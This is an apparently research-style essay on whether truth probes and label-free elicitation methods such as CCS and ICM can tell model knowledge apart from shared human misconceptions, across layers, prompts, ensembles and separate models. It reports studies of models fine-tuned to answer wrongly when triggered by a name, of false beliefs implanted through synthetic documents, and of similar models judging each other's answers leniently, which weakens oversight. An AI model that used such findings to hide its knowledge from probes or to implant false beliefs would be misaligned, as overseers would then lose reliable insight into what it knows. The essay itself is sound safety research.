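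We may also be unable to read the middle column in the way the test requires. The confidence term in the CCS loss penalises outputs near 0.5, so if the training set includes questions on which people have no view, training pushes even a human-belief feature away from 0.5. Canavan and colleagues tested a related case by mixing maths solutions with political value statements, which have no agreed true answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the political statements. None of the methods did this reliably, so a confident output is not good evidence that the model has information about the answer. The test can also reject a good candidate, since a truth feature will be near 0.5 on questions that neither people nor the model can answer.

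### What comparisons of model and human errors have found

Studies have compared language models' errors with people's in several ways, and the results look contradictory at first. None of the studies measured f for a probe, but they give some idea of what to expect.

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans collected 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes that answer likely. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. On ordinary questions with the same sentence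 structure, larger models did better. These two sets of questions provide the matched comparison required by the procedure above, and the results suggest that e fell and f rose as these models grew.

The 58% is a poor guide to f itself. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and more than half of the final set passed this filter. The filtering makes GPT-3 look more prone to misconceptions than it was. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, which has the opposite effect.

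The trend with size has since disappeared. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human accuracy and that more capable models now tended to score higher, even without training as assistants. It attributes part of the improvement to training aimed at truthfulness, and acknowledges that developers may have targeted TruthfulQA or similar questions.

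High scores on TruthfulQA have also become harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version with the question hidden, and the benchmark's creators wrote the new version in response. The revision did not solve the problem, since Namjoo and colleagues cite a small language model that reached 83% on a revised version without seeing the questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports evidence of contamination, meaning that test material has entered training text. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer repeats human errors, although TruthfulQA was good evidence that the models of 2021 did.

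*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It uses 3,202 exam questions with four options each, along with records of which options real students chose. It measures how often a model's wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the students a third of the time. Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters matched them 51.6% and 59.3% of the time, respectively. If we assume that some errors copy the students' most common wrong answer and the rest are random, the copied share is about 27% for the small model and 39% for the large one.

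These are percentages of each model's own mistakes, so they don't show that larger models follow human error more. The small model made 1,781 mistakes and the large one 435. Over the whole set, the small model gave the students' favourite wrong answer on about 29% of questions and the large one on about 8%. Calculating f requires knowing how often a model repeats the human answer when people are wrong. The study reports how often it does so when the model is wrong, which could be high even for a model that rarely errs.

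The students' most popular wrong answer is also often not a misconception in the sense used here. On average, about 60% of students got a question right, so on many questions only a minority chose the most popular wrong option. When Liu and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options, the figures dropped sharply, to 39.0% for the small model and 42.6% for the large one, not far above the one-third expected by chance. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from comparing the same options side by side.

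In BrainBench, by contrast, different abstracts tended to be difficult for language models and for human experts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built the benchmark from 200 abstracts of neuroscience papers. Each abstract comes in two versions, the original and one with altered findings, and the task is to pick the original. Language models averaged 81.4% accuracy and neuroscientists 63.4%. The researchers then ranked the abstracts by difficulty, separately for each model and for the human experts. On average, the rankings correlated at 0.15 between a model and the experts, and at 0.75 between one model and another.

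The correlation of 0.15 is probably a little too low, because the human difficulty scores are noisy and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The scores come from 1,011 expert judgements, or about five per abstract. If the true difficulty varied between abstracts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, removing the noise would raise the correlation to about 0.2, still far below 0.75. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found the same pattern on 100 further test cases. When they weighted each judgement by confidence, adding a human to a team of models always made the team more accurate, even though the models were better on their own. This would be hard to explain if people and models made the same mistakes.

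Average scores can't show whether a candidate follows human misconceptions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict American football games from the teams' earlier results. People were right 60.6% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time. Two forecasters with those scores could have no errors in common, or the better one could be wrong only on games the other also got wrong. To tell which is true, we have to compare their answers game by game.

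The student and BrainBench studies are compatible because the student study compares which wrong options people and models choose, while the BrainBench study compares which questions they find hard. Two students can struggle with different questions and still choose the popular wrong option when they make a mistake. The questions also differ. Exam writers tend to choose wrong options that tempt students, and the mistakes behind those options appear in textbooks, forums and homework help. The BrainBench findings were new, so the training text held no popular wrong answer for a model to copy, and the neuroscientists were mostly uncertain about them rather than confidently mistaken. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that models and experts find different things hard to predict, but little evidence about whether models would resist a mistake that all neuroscientists shared.

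### Misconceptions that someone has already corrected

Every question in TruthfulQA comes with a source for the true answer, such as a Wikipedia page. Any test set of this kind needs sources, because the people who write it must know that the usual answer to a question is false before they can list it as a misconception. They usually learned this from something published, which is likely to be in the model's training text too. We therefore can't measure f on misconceptions that nobody has corrected, which are the dangerous ones.

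We have good reason to expect f to be higher on uncorrected misconceptions. A network trained on the internet has seen many sentences of the form "contrary to popular belief, ...", and it can learn to classify a myth as false from these alone. A feature that tracked the opinion of well-informed writers would do very well on TruthfulQA, but it would fail on the aether in 1882, when well-informed writers mistakenly believed in it.

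For the candidate with f = 0.2 and e = 0.2, agreement lowers the chance of error from 10% to 2.7%. But suppose that half of the misconceptions in actual use are uncorrected, and that the candidate repeats those 80% of the time, as often as it gives the human answer when people are right. Its overall f is then 0.5, and its agreement lowers the chance of error only to 6.5%. If all the misconceptions are uncorrected, the chance stays at 10%. Both figures are well above the test's interval of 1.8% to 4.0%, which reflects only the limited number of questions. Testing more corrected misconceptions would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to actual use.

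One partial check is to sort the test questions by how often the correction appears in the training text. If f is 0.05 for myths with thousands of published corrections and 0.3 for those with a handful, it should be even higher for those with none. If f stays flat as corrections become rarer, the candidate probably relies on something other than the corrections. This check requires a searchable copy of the training text, and applying its result to uncorrected misconceptions is still an extrapolation. Researchers can also create misconceptions without a correction, either by implanting a false belief in a model or by training a model only on text from before the correction.

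### What Internal Coherence Maximization shows

The problem of corrected misconceptions affects how we should read one of the most impressive results for label-free methods. The result comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the label-searching method of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It gives each possible set of true/false labels a score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

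Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the language model assigns to each label after seeing all the others. A contradiction is a pair of labels that cannot both be right, such as "true" for two conflicting answers to the same question. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model predicts from the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually discards the change, but sometimes keeps it, which helps it escape a poor starting point. It keeps such changes less often as the search goes on.

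The researchers used the resulting labels to train Llama 3.1 70B to classify answers from TruthfulQA, and compared the outcome with several alternatives:

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Training on the correct labels | 92.0% |
| Training on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% |
| Asking the untrained model directly | about 60% |

This is strong evidence that the model had information separating these myths from the truth, even though direct questions revealed little of it. ICM recovered that information without being given any answers. If ICM is about equally accurate on true and false answers, its f on these misconceptions is around 0.09. That counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a label-free search would settle on whatever most people say.

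The result does not show that ICM found truth rather than informed opinion. The paper argues that the model had not simply memorised the benchmark, because its direct answers were poor and the researchers had changed the format of the questions. That is a reasonable response to the concern that the model had seen the benchmark's answers, but it doesn't address whether the model had learned from corrections in Wikipedia and elsewhere. Labels that marked every debunked claim "false" would be highly predictable and free of contradictions, whether or not the debunkers were right.

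*How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* describes a small experiment in which a language model looked at labels produced without supervision and described the two groups. One held carefully qualified statements that reflect scientific consensus, and the other held myths, urban legends and exaggerations. A model's explanation of a set of labels is not very reliable evidence. But a feature that distinguished the style of a fact-checker from the style of a rumour, as the model described, would score very well on TruthfulQA. It would not have helped with the aether, a false theory that was stated in the tone of scientific consensus.

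ICM can also recover opinions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to infer how people in particular countries answer survey questions. Examples labelled by ICM let a model predict the majority answer in each country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real survey answers. Scrambling the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate lowered performance by about eight points. A population's mistakes form a coherent pattern, as its opinions do, so searching for coherence does not by itself favor the truth.

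The prompts in that study named the country, so ICM was finding what the researchers had asked for. On TruthfulQA they asked for truth, but the results of Canavan and colleagues make it doubtful that this is enough to steer the search. They used politicians' statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning, and most of the label-free methods they tried found political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. They did not test ICM, but they did test a method that needs less compute and yields labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth.

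The best evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgement comes from a different task in the original paper, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels, while human judges reached 60%. No published correction could have given the model these answers, because they depend on facts about individual bloggers. But the judges were close to guessing, so this is a case of human ignorance rather than misconception, like the middle column of the table for Burns's test. A comparable test for misconceptions would run ICM on a model whose training text repeatedly stated a mistake with confidence and contained evidence against it, but never stated the correction.

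## Different layers, probes and prompts within one model

The easiest way to get more candidates is to take them all from one network. A medium-sized language model has about thirty layers with thousands of activations each, and anyone who has saved those activations can fit as many probes as they like. The probes can read different layers, follow different directions within a layer, start from different random weights, or use differently worded prompts. But they all read the same network, which was trained on a single body of text.

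### Finding a second direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. To find a second direction, one removes the first from the data and searches again:

1. Train a CCS probe and scale its list of weights, w, to length 1.
2. For each list of activations x, work out how far it extends along w, which is the product x·w, and subtract that part: x′ = x − (x·w)w.
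3. Train a new CCS probe on the x′ values. Nothing along w is left for it to use, so its direction is perpendicular to the first.
4. Subtract both directions and repeat.

An Alignment Forum post from 2023, *what discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, calls this procedure Recursive CCS and credits the idea to the researcher Nora Belrose. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was right 92% of the time, and removing its direction lowered the next probe's accuracy only to 91%. Accuracy was still only slightly lower after 20 rounds. Burns had hoped for a handful of candidates, but the procedure found at least 20. Mixtures of good candidates also tend to be good candidates, so the post estimates that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, while Burns had imagined one to three.

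However, 20 perpendicular directions need not be 20 different features. Suppose a network stores a single human belief in two activations, with a little noise. The activations are (2.1, 1.9) for a statement that people accept and (−1.9, −2.1) for one that they reject. A probe that reads the first number separates the two statements. Removing that direction leaves 1.9 and −2.1 in the second number, so a new probe perpendicular to the first can read the same belief and separate the statements just as well.

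If the first probe had read the average of the two numbers instead, removing its direction would have left (0.1, −0.1) for both statements, and a second probe could not have distinguished them. Similarly, when the post's experiments on real activations removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, accuracy fell to about 50%, even for probes trained with labels. This is weak evidence that the 20 directions were noisy copies of one feature, because made-up data with two separate informative features can behave the same way.

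Burns proposed looking for a second direction that is uncorrelated with the first. If this means that the two probes' outputs must be uncorrelated, the requirement is too strict. Suppose half the questions in a set have the answer "yes" and the first candidate outputs "yes" half the time. An uncorrelated candidate will agree with it on only half the questions, so if the first is wrong on 8% of them, the second must be wrong on at least 42%. The requirement would also exclude the pair that Burns hoped to find. If people are right on 90% of the questions, a truth feature and a human-belief feature agree on 90% of them, so finding either one first would rule out the other. We want candidates that agree where people are right and differ where people are wrong, and requiring perpendicular weights instead would not guarantee this.

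### Components and random seeds

Schouten and Bloem found a way to get every direction at once. Write x⁺ and x⁻ for the activations of a statement and its negation, after subtracting the averages as CCS does. Their main method amounts to giving each direction n a score:

score(n) = sum over all pairs of (n·x⁺)(n·x⁻)

The product is strongly negative when a probe along n gives large, opposite outputs for the two texts. Standard linear algebra finds the direction of length 1 with the lowest score, then the lowest-scoring direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same list every time. The method matched the accuracy of CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

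The best-scoring direction is not always the one we want. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the top direction sorted answers by whether they described something pleasant or unpleasant, with guests going hungry at one end and guests being gracious at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

An older technique, principal component analysis, ranks directions by how much the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ vary along them. Schouten and Bloem report the accuracy of the leading components at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B:

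| Statements | Where the probe reads | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Answer word | 99% | 63% | 55% | 41% |
| Cities and countries | Full stop after it | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% |
| Number comparisons | Full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% |
| Film reviews | Full stop | 87% | 51% | 52% | 49% |
| COPA | Answer word | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% |

Moving the probe by one token, from the answer to the full stop, shifts the useful component from first to second in the ranking. Without labels, the ranking doesn't show which component is useful.

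Random seeds add even less diversity. Schouten and Bloem trained each CCS probe from 30 different starting points. Accuracy stayed near 99% on the city statements, but on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, it ranged from 49% to 90% when the probes read the answer word. The unstable datasets were those in which several features compete, as sentiment does in COPA. So a new seed tends to give either the same candidate or a feature unrelated to the question.

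### What changes from layer to layer

Layers look more promising, because a network does different work at different depths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted labelled probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

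These early probes seem to detect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". They label "Paris is not in Australia" false because Paris and Australia don't belong together, even though the sentence is true. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a general direction that works with or without "not" accounted for about 10%. Each accounted for about a third at layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that. Schouten and Bloem also found both directions in Llama 2, where the first direction in their ranking tracked the truth of the whole sentence and the second tracked the truth of the sentence without its "not".

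The early probes' errors have little to do with human belief. Nobody thinks that Paris is in Australia, and the errors come from grammar that the network hasn't processed yet. Errors in arithmetic have a similar cause, since earlier layers have done less of the computation. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and the feature took shape in much later layers. A useful direction also emerged late for statements that require counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

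Errors of this kind can make a panel look diverse without making it more informative. Suppose an early-layer candidate gives the human answer to every plain statement and the opposite answer to every negated one, and that half of the misconceptions and half of the controls are negated. Then f = 0.5 and 1 − e = 0.5, so the ratio is 1. A late-layer feature that always gives the human answer would disagree with this candidate on half of all statements, so the two would look independent. But if people are wrong about 10% of the statements, they are also wrong about 10% of those on which the two features agree.

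The early-layer candidate would presumably output "true" for the claim that the aether transmits light, since the words "aether" and "light" appear together in the books of 1882. Such an association is, if anything, closer to what people write than a later-layer feature is.

The case for comparing layers is stronger. A network might retrieve the popular answer first and correct it later. For example, "Sydney" and "Australia" often occur together, so an early layer might favour Sydney as the capital before a later one favours Canberra. Two layers would then disagree more often on misconceptions than on controls, and the later candidate's agreement with people would lower the odds of error. None of these studies measured f layer by layer, though this would be easy to do with matched sets of misconceptions and controls. The effect would occur only in a network that had learned the correction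 or inferred it from other evidence. If the 1882 model learned physics from people who believed in the aether, and no layer inferred from other evidence that it doesn't exist, comparing layers would not reveal the error.

### Rephrasing the prompt

Changing the prompt can produce a very different direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted under differently worded questions pointed in similar directions, so asking for an evaluation seems to matter more than the exact wording.

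Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the same kind of change when they put a passage before a statement. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations for a true completion and a false one, with and without the passage. The two differences were almost perpendicular in the early layers and grew more alike in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most alike near layer 15. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

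These angles are a poor guide to how much new information a prompt provides, because perpendicular directions can carry the same belief, as in the example with two activations. The instruction can still improve a candidate. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums transferred to the factual retrieval tasks with an average AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements and 1.0 with an instruction to assess them. Better accuracy on questions like these reduces e, but it reduces f only if the new wording brings out a correction that the old wording didn't.

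### Quirky models and hidden knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) showed that a model's activations can preserve a correct answer when the model has learned to output a wrong one. The paper introduced 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make errors that followed fixed rules whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The same models answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" instead.

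When tested on Bob prompts, middle-layer probes fitted to activations from prompts where the model was truthful usually tracked the correct answer, even though the model's output was wrong. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. This is encouraging for detecting knowledge that models hide, and it is one reason to take candidates from middle layers, where the final answer has less influence.

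This result does not show progress on misconceptions, because the probe only separates a quirky model's output from its stored knowledge. The output follows Bob, while the stored knowledge is mostly correct because the text the model learned from was mostly correct on these questions. With a misconception, the stored knowledge is itself mistaken, so we would need to separate what the model has learned from how the world is.

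If the model trained on text up to 1882 were fine-tuned to deny that the aether exists whenever Bob is in the prompt, its output in those cases would be right but its stored belief would be wrong. An ideal probe would recover the stored answer, "the aether exists", instead of the output. That would be a success by the standard of the quirky-models test, even though the answer is false.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also argues that an imperfect method can be useful if its errors are not correlated with those of humans or of the model's outputs. That is the right aim. Middle-layer probes largely avoid sharing the outputs' errors, but the Bob experiments can't test whether they also avoid sharing human errors, because people already know the correct labels.

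### Ensembles of hundreds of probes

If we can't tell which direction tracks truth, we could combine a great many of them and hope that truth wins. Canavan and colleagues tested this hope, along with the label-free methods it was meant to improve, on datasets built to cause trouble:

| Data | What the method should identify | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | The correct one of two solutions | A professor's opinion, odd punctuation or a change of tense marks one solution at random |
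| LIAR | Accurate political statements | The statements also differ in political leaning |
| Civil Comments | Comments with a chosen property, such as sexual explicitness | The comments also differ in another property, such as toxicity |
| School maths, unbalanced | Correct solutions | The share of correct solutions in training varies from 0% to 100% |
| Ctrl-Z | Malicious computer commands | Up to 100% of the training examples are safe |
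| School maths mixed with political opinions | Correct solutions, with middling scores for opinions | The opinions have no correct answer |

The experiments compared prompting methods with CCS, the first principal component, untrained random probes and a probe trained on an easy labelled task (judging which of two numbers is larger). They also included a probe trained on a mixture of the CCS loss and the easy labels. The ensembles summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components.

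The weights in the sum came from one of two rules. Consensus weighting adds probes to the ensemble one at a time. A probe that agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples gets a weight of 1, and any other probe gets −1, which reverses its answers. The second rule weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy task, giving a probe that scores 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5.

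The ensembles of principal components had one clear success. When the prompt asked whether the LIAR statements were factually correct, they were the only method whose labels did not match political leaning better than they matched accuracy. Perhaps some of the lower components encoded accuracy, which a method that reads only the first component would miss.

The success did not carry over to Civil Comments. When the prompt asked for sexually explicit comments, the ensembles matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. So did every other method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which has a model label some examples and then uses those labels as examples for the next round. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally to the sum worsened performance on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. On the mixture of maths and political opinions,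 no label-free or easy-task method scored above 60% on a measure of confidence. On this measure, 50% means that the scores for the two kinds of statement look alike, and 100% is ideal.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that bootstrapped few-shot prompting on that mixture ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The method looks for labels that are consistent with each other, and answers that share a political outlook are very consistent.

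The tests with unbalanced training sets also matter for misconceptions, because most answers on a list of accepted human answers are probably right. CCS and the first principal component did markedly worse when every maths solution in training was correct. All the "Yes" texts are then true and all the "No" texts false, so subtracting each group's average removes the truth along with the answer word. This explanation does not predict that the same methods would do as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect, but they did. On Ctrl-Z with 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on the easy task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one.

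Consensus weighting strengthens whatever feature most of the probes share, so if most of them pick up human belief, the ensemble will track it more faithfully than any single probe does. Weighting by the easy task rewards probes that can compare numbers, so a probe that tracks human belief can score perfectly. The LIAR result is encouraging evidence that an ensemble can avoid a prominent distraction. But LIAR's accuracy labels come from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so a feature that tracked the opinion of careful journalists would score as well as one that tracked truth. All the probes in an ensemble read the same layer, the one where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, so the experiments don't test the effect of mixing layers.

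One could also remove the distraction before fitting a probe. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts in each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and normalised each group separately. If half the prompts end in "banana" and the rest in "shed", the two halves fall into different groups, and normalising removes the difference between the words. On Mistral 7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on such prompts from 53% to 77%. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with a professor's opinion and saw no appreciable improvement.

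The method also fails to remove human belief, because the step that protects truth protects belief too. To avoid erasing truth, the method groups pairs by their averages, in which anything that flips between the "Yes" text and the "No" text cancels out. What people believe flips in the same way. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate knowledge in general from simulated knowledge.

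### When a model learns a falsehood as fact

This suggests that a mistake in the training text will look true whichever layer, probe or prompt is used within a network. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Believe It or Not*, because they added the mistakes to the training text themselves. Their most effective technique was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that treat a false claim as established fact.

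The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used it to write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then criticised and revised them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In one case, the model learned the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then used the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

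To test the activations, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe with correct labels on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to pairs of statements, an implanted falsehood and the fact it replaced, and counted an error when the probe classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false. In a harder test, they used an "adversarial" probe to look for any direction that could expose the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe with correct labels on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact.

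| Type of false fact | Example | Standard probe's error rate | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | In January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS | High | Missed all |
| Event before the data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | High | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | High | Caught |
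| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Lower | Caught |

The standard probe had an advantage over a label-free one because it learned from correct answers. It generalised well to other simple true and false statements, but it still usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true, except for the blatant ones. For a candidate of this kind, f is high on mistakes that the model has learned as fact, while e is low on ordinary questions, so its agreement with such a mistake is very weak evidence.

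Stating the falsehood in a persuasive prompt, without extra training, also gave the standard probe a high error rate. But when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted beliefs largely collapsed, while the trained ones weakened only slightly. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra thinking barely changed beliefs implanted by training. Changing the prompt is therefore a poor way to expose a mistake the model learned in training, though it works well for one that came from a prompt.

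The results were different for blatant errors. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Varied prompts would produce disagreement in such a case. The model probably still recognized the error because it had already learned a lot of physics that conflicts with the law, and training on 40,000 documents did not erase that knowledge.

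The adversarial probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it needed labels for other implanted facts, so someone already had to know which of those were false. It may also have relied on clues that a natural misconception would not leave. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe and found features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. When they left the implanted true facts out of the training data, the probe caught more of the false events from before the cutoff, which suggests that it was partly detecting the artificial training. They caution that distinguishing an implanted fact from other facts doesn't show that the model disbelieves it.

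The misses are more worrying. For the events before the cutoff, three out of five is too small a sample to say much (the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%). The false versions of events after the cutoff most closely resemble a mistake that nobody has corrected, because the model's training text never contradicted them, and the probe missed every one. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so versions in which those events did not happen were often plausible to the model even before the extra training. The aether was similarly plausible in 1882 because it fitted everything else that physicists wrote about light.

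Natural misconceptions could be easier to detect than implanted ones because real writing often contains doubts, anomalies and rival theories that a network could learn from, whereas the synthetic documents all supported the false claim. But for most of the implanted facts, the model had learned the correct version first, and the standard probe still failed. Detection would be harder in this respect for a model that has only ever seen the misconception.

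Slocum and colleagues read only one layer in each probing experiment. The standard probe used layer 35 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and the adversarial probe used layer 15 of 32 in the smaller one. The original baking temperature might therefore survive in a layer they didn't read, as the correct answers did in the middle layers of the quirky models. Researchers could test this by implanting the same facts, fitting probes at every layer and along many directions, and counting how often all the probes classify the falsehood as true. Some probe might classify the false baking temperature as false. But the model never learned the correct version of an event after the cutoff, so other layers probably don't contain it either.

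## Different models trained on similar text

Candidates can also come from separate networks. Developers use different architectures, model sizes and random starting weights, and they filter data and train assistants differently. But they all start with much the same web pages, books, encyclopedias and code. Taking a candidate from a second model therefore changes almost everything that shaped it except the human writing it was learned from.

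Researchers have compared hundreds of models by their answers to test questions, but hardly any by their truth probes. Answers are only a rough guide to truth features, since a probe might avoid some habits the model learned in assistant training. But answers do show how much the errors of separately built models overlap.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 such questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

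| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option, average pair | Same wrong option if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

The random rates differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and HELM's have four. If we assume that some joint errors come from a shared tendency to choose one wrong option, and that in the rest the models agree only by chance, the shared tendency accounts for about 34% of joint errors on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM.

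Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others are held fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and a base architecture 7.6. On HELM, where the architectures are often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rose from 60% to about 74%, even with different developers.

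Models from different developers are not always different models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but separate training seems very unlikely to have produced such a match. Someone assembling a panel should check for pairs like this before counting its members as separate models.

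More accurate models agree more often on questions where both are marked wrong, but at least part of this rise can be explained without better models converging on the same false beliefs. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions and two models give the true answer to all of those. If both models are marked wrong on the same 30% of questions, the key's mistakes make up a fifteenth of their joint failures. If they are marked wrong together on only 5%, the key's mistakes make up two-fifths, and on those questions the models agree because they are right. Accurate models will also have stopped making careless errors, which scatter across the wrong options, so questions with one very tempting wrong option make up a larger share of what they still miss. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options as equally attractive.

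### Correcting for accuracy, then for difficulty

Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, however different they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

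Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Write p₁ and p₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. With four options per question,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/3

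We divide by 3 because two unrelated models that are both wrong will pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. If p₁ = p₂ = 0.8, expected agreement is 0.653, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.813. If observed agreement is 0.757 for the weaker pair and 0.869 for the stronger pair, both pairs have a CAPA of about 0.30, so they are equally similar by this measure. Even after this adjustment for accuracy, Goel and colleagues find that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

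This affects anyone who uses one developer's model to check another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

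CAPA corrects for how many questions each model gets wrong, but not for which questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is so easy that two models get all of it right. On the other half, each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the other, and picks one of the three wrong options at random when it fails. Both models are 80% accurate overall. Their observed agreement is 0.707, which gives a CAPA of 0.15 even though their answers to each question are independent.

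*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyses both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every model an ability and every item a difficulty, then measures the remaining correlation between models. This correlation is far lower than with methods that ignore difficulty, and for some pairs of models it changes from strongly positive to slightly negative.

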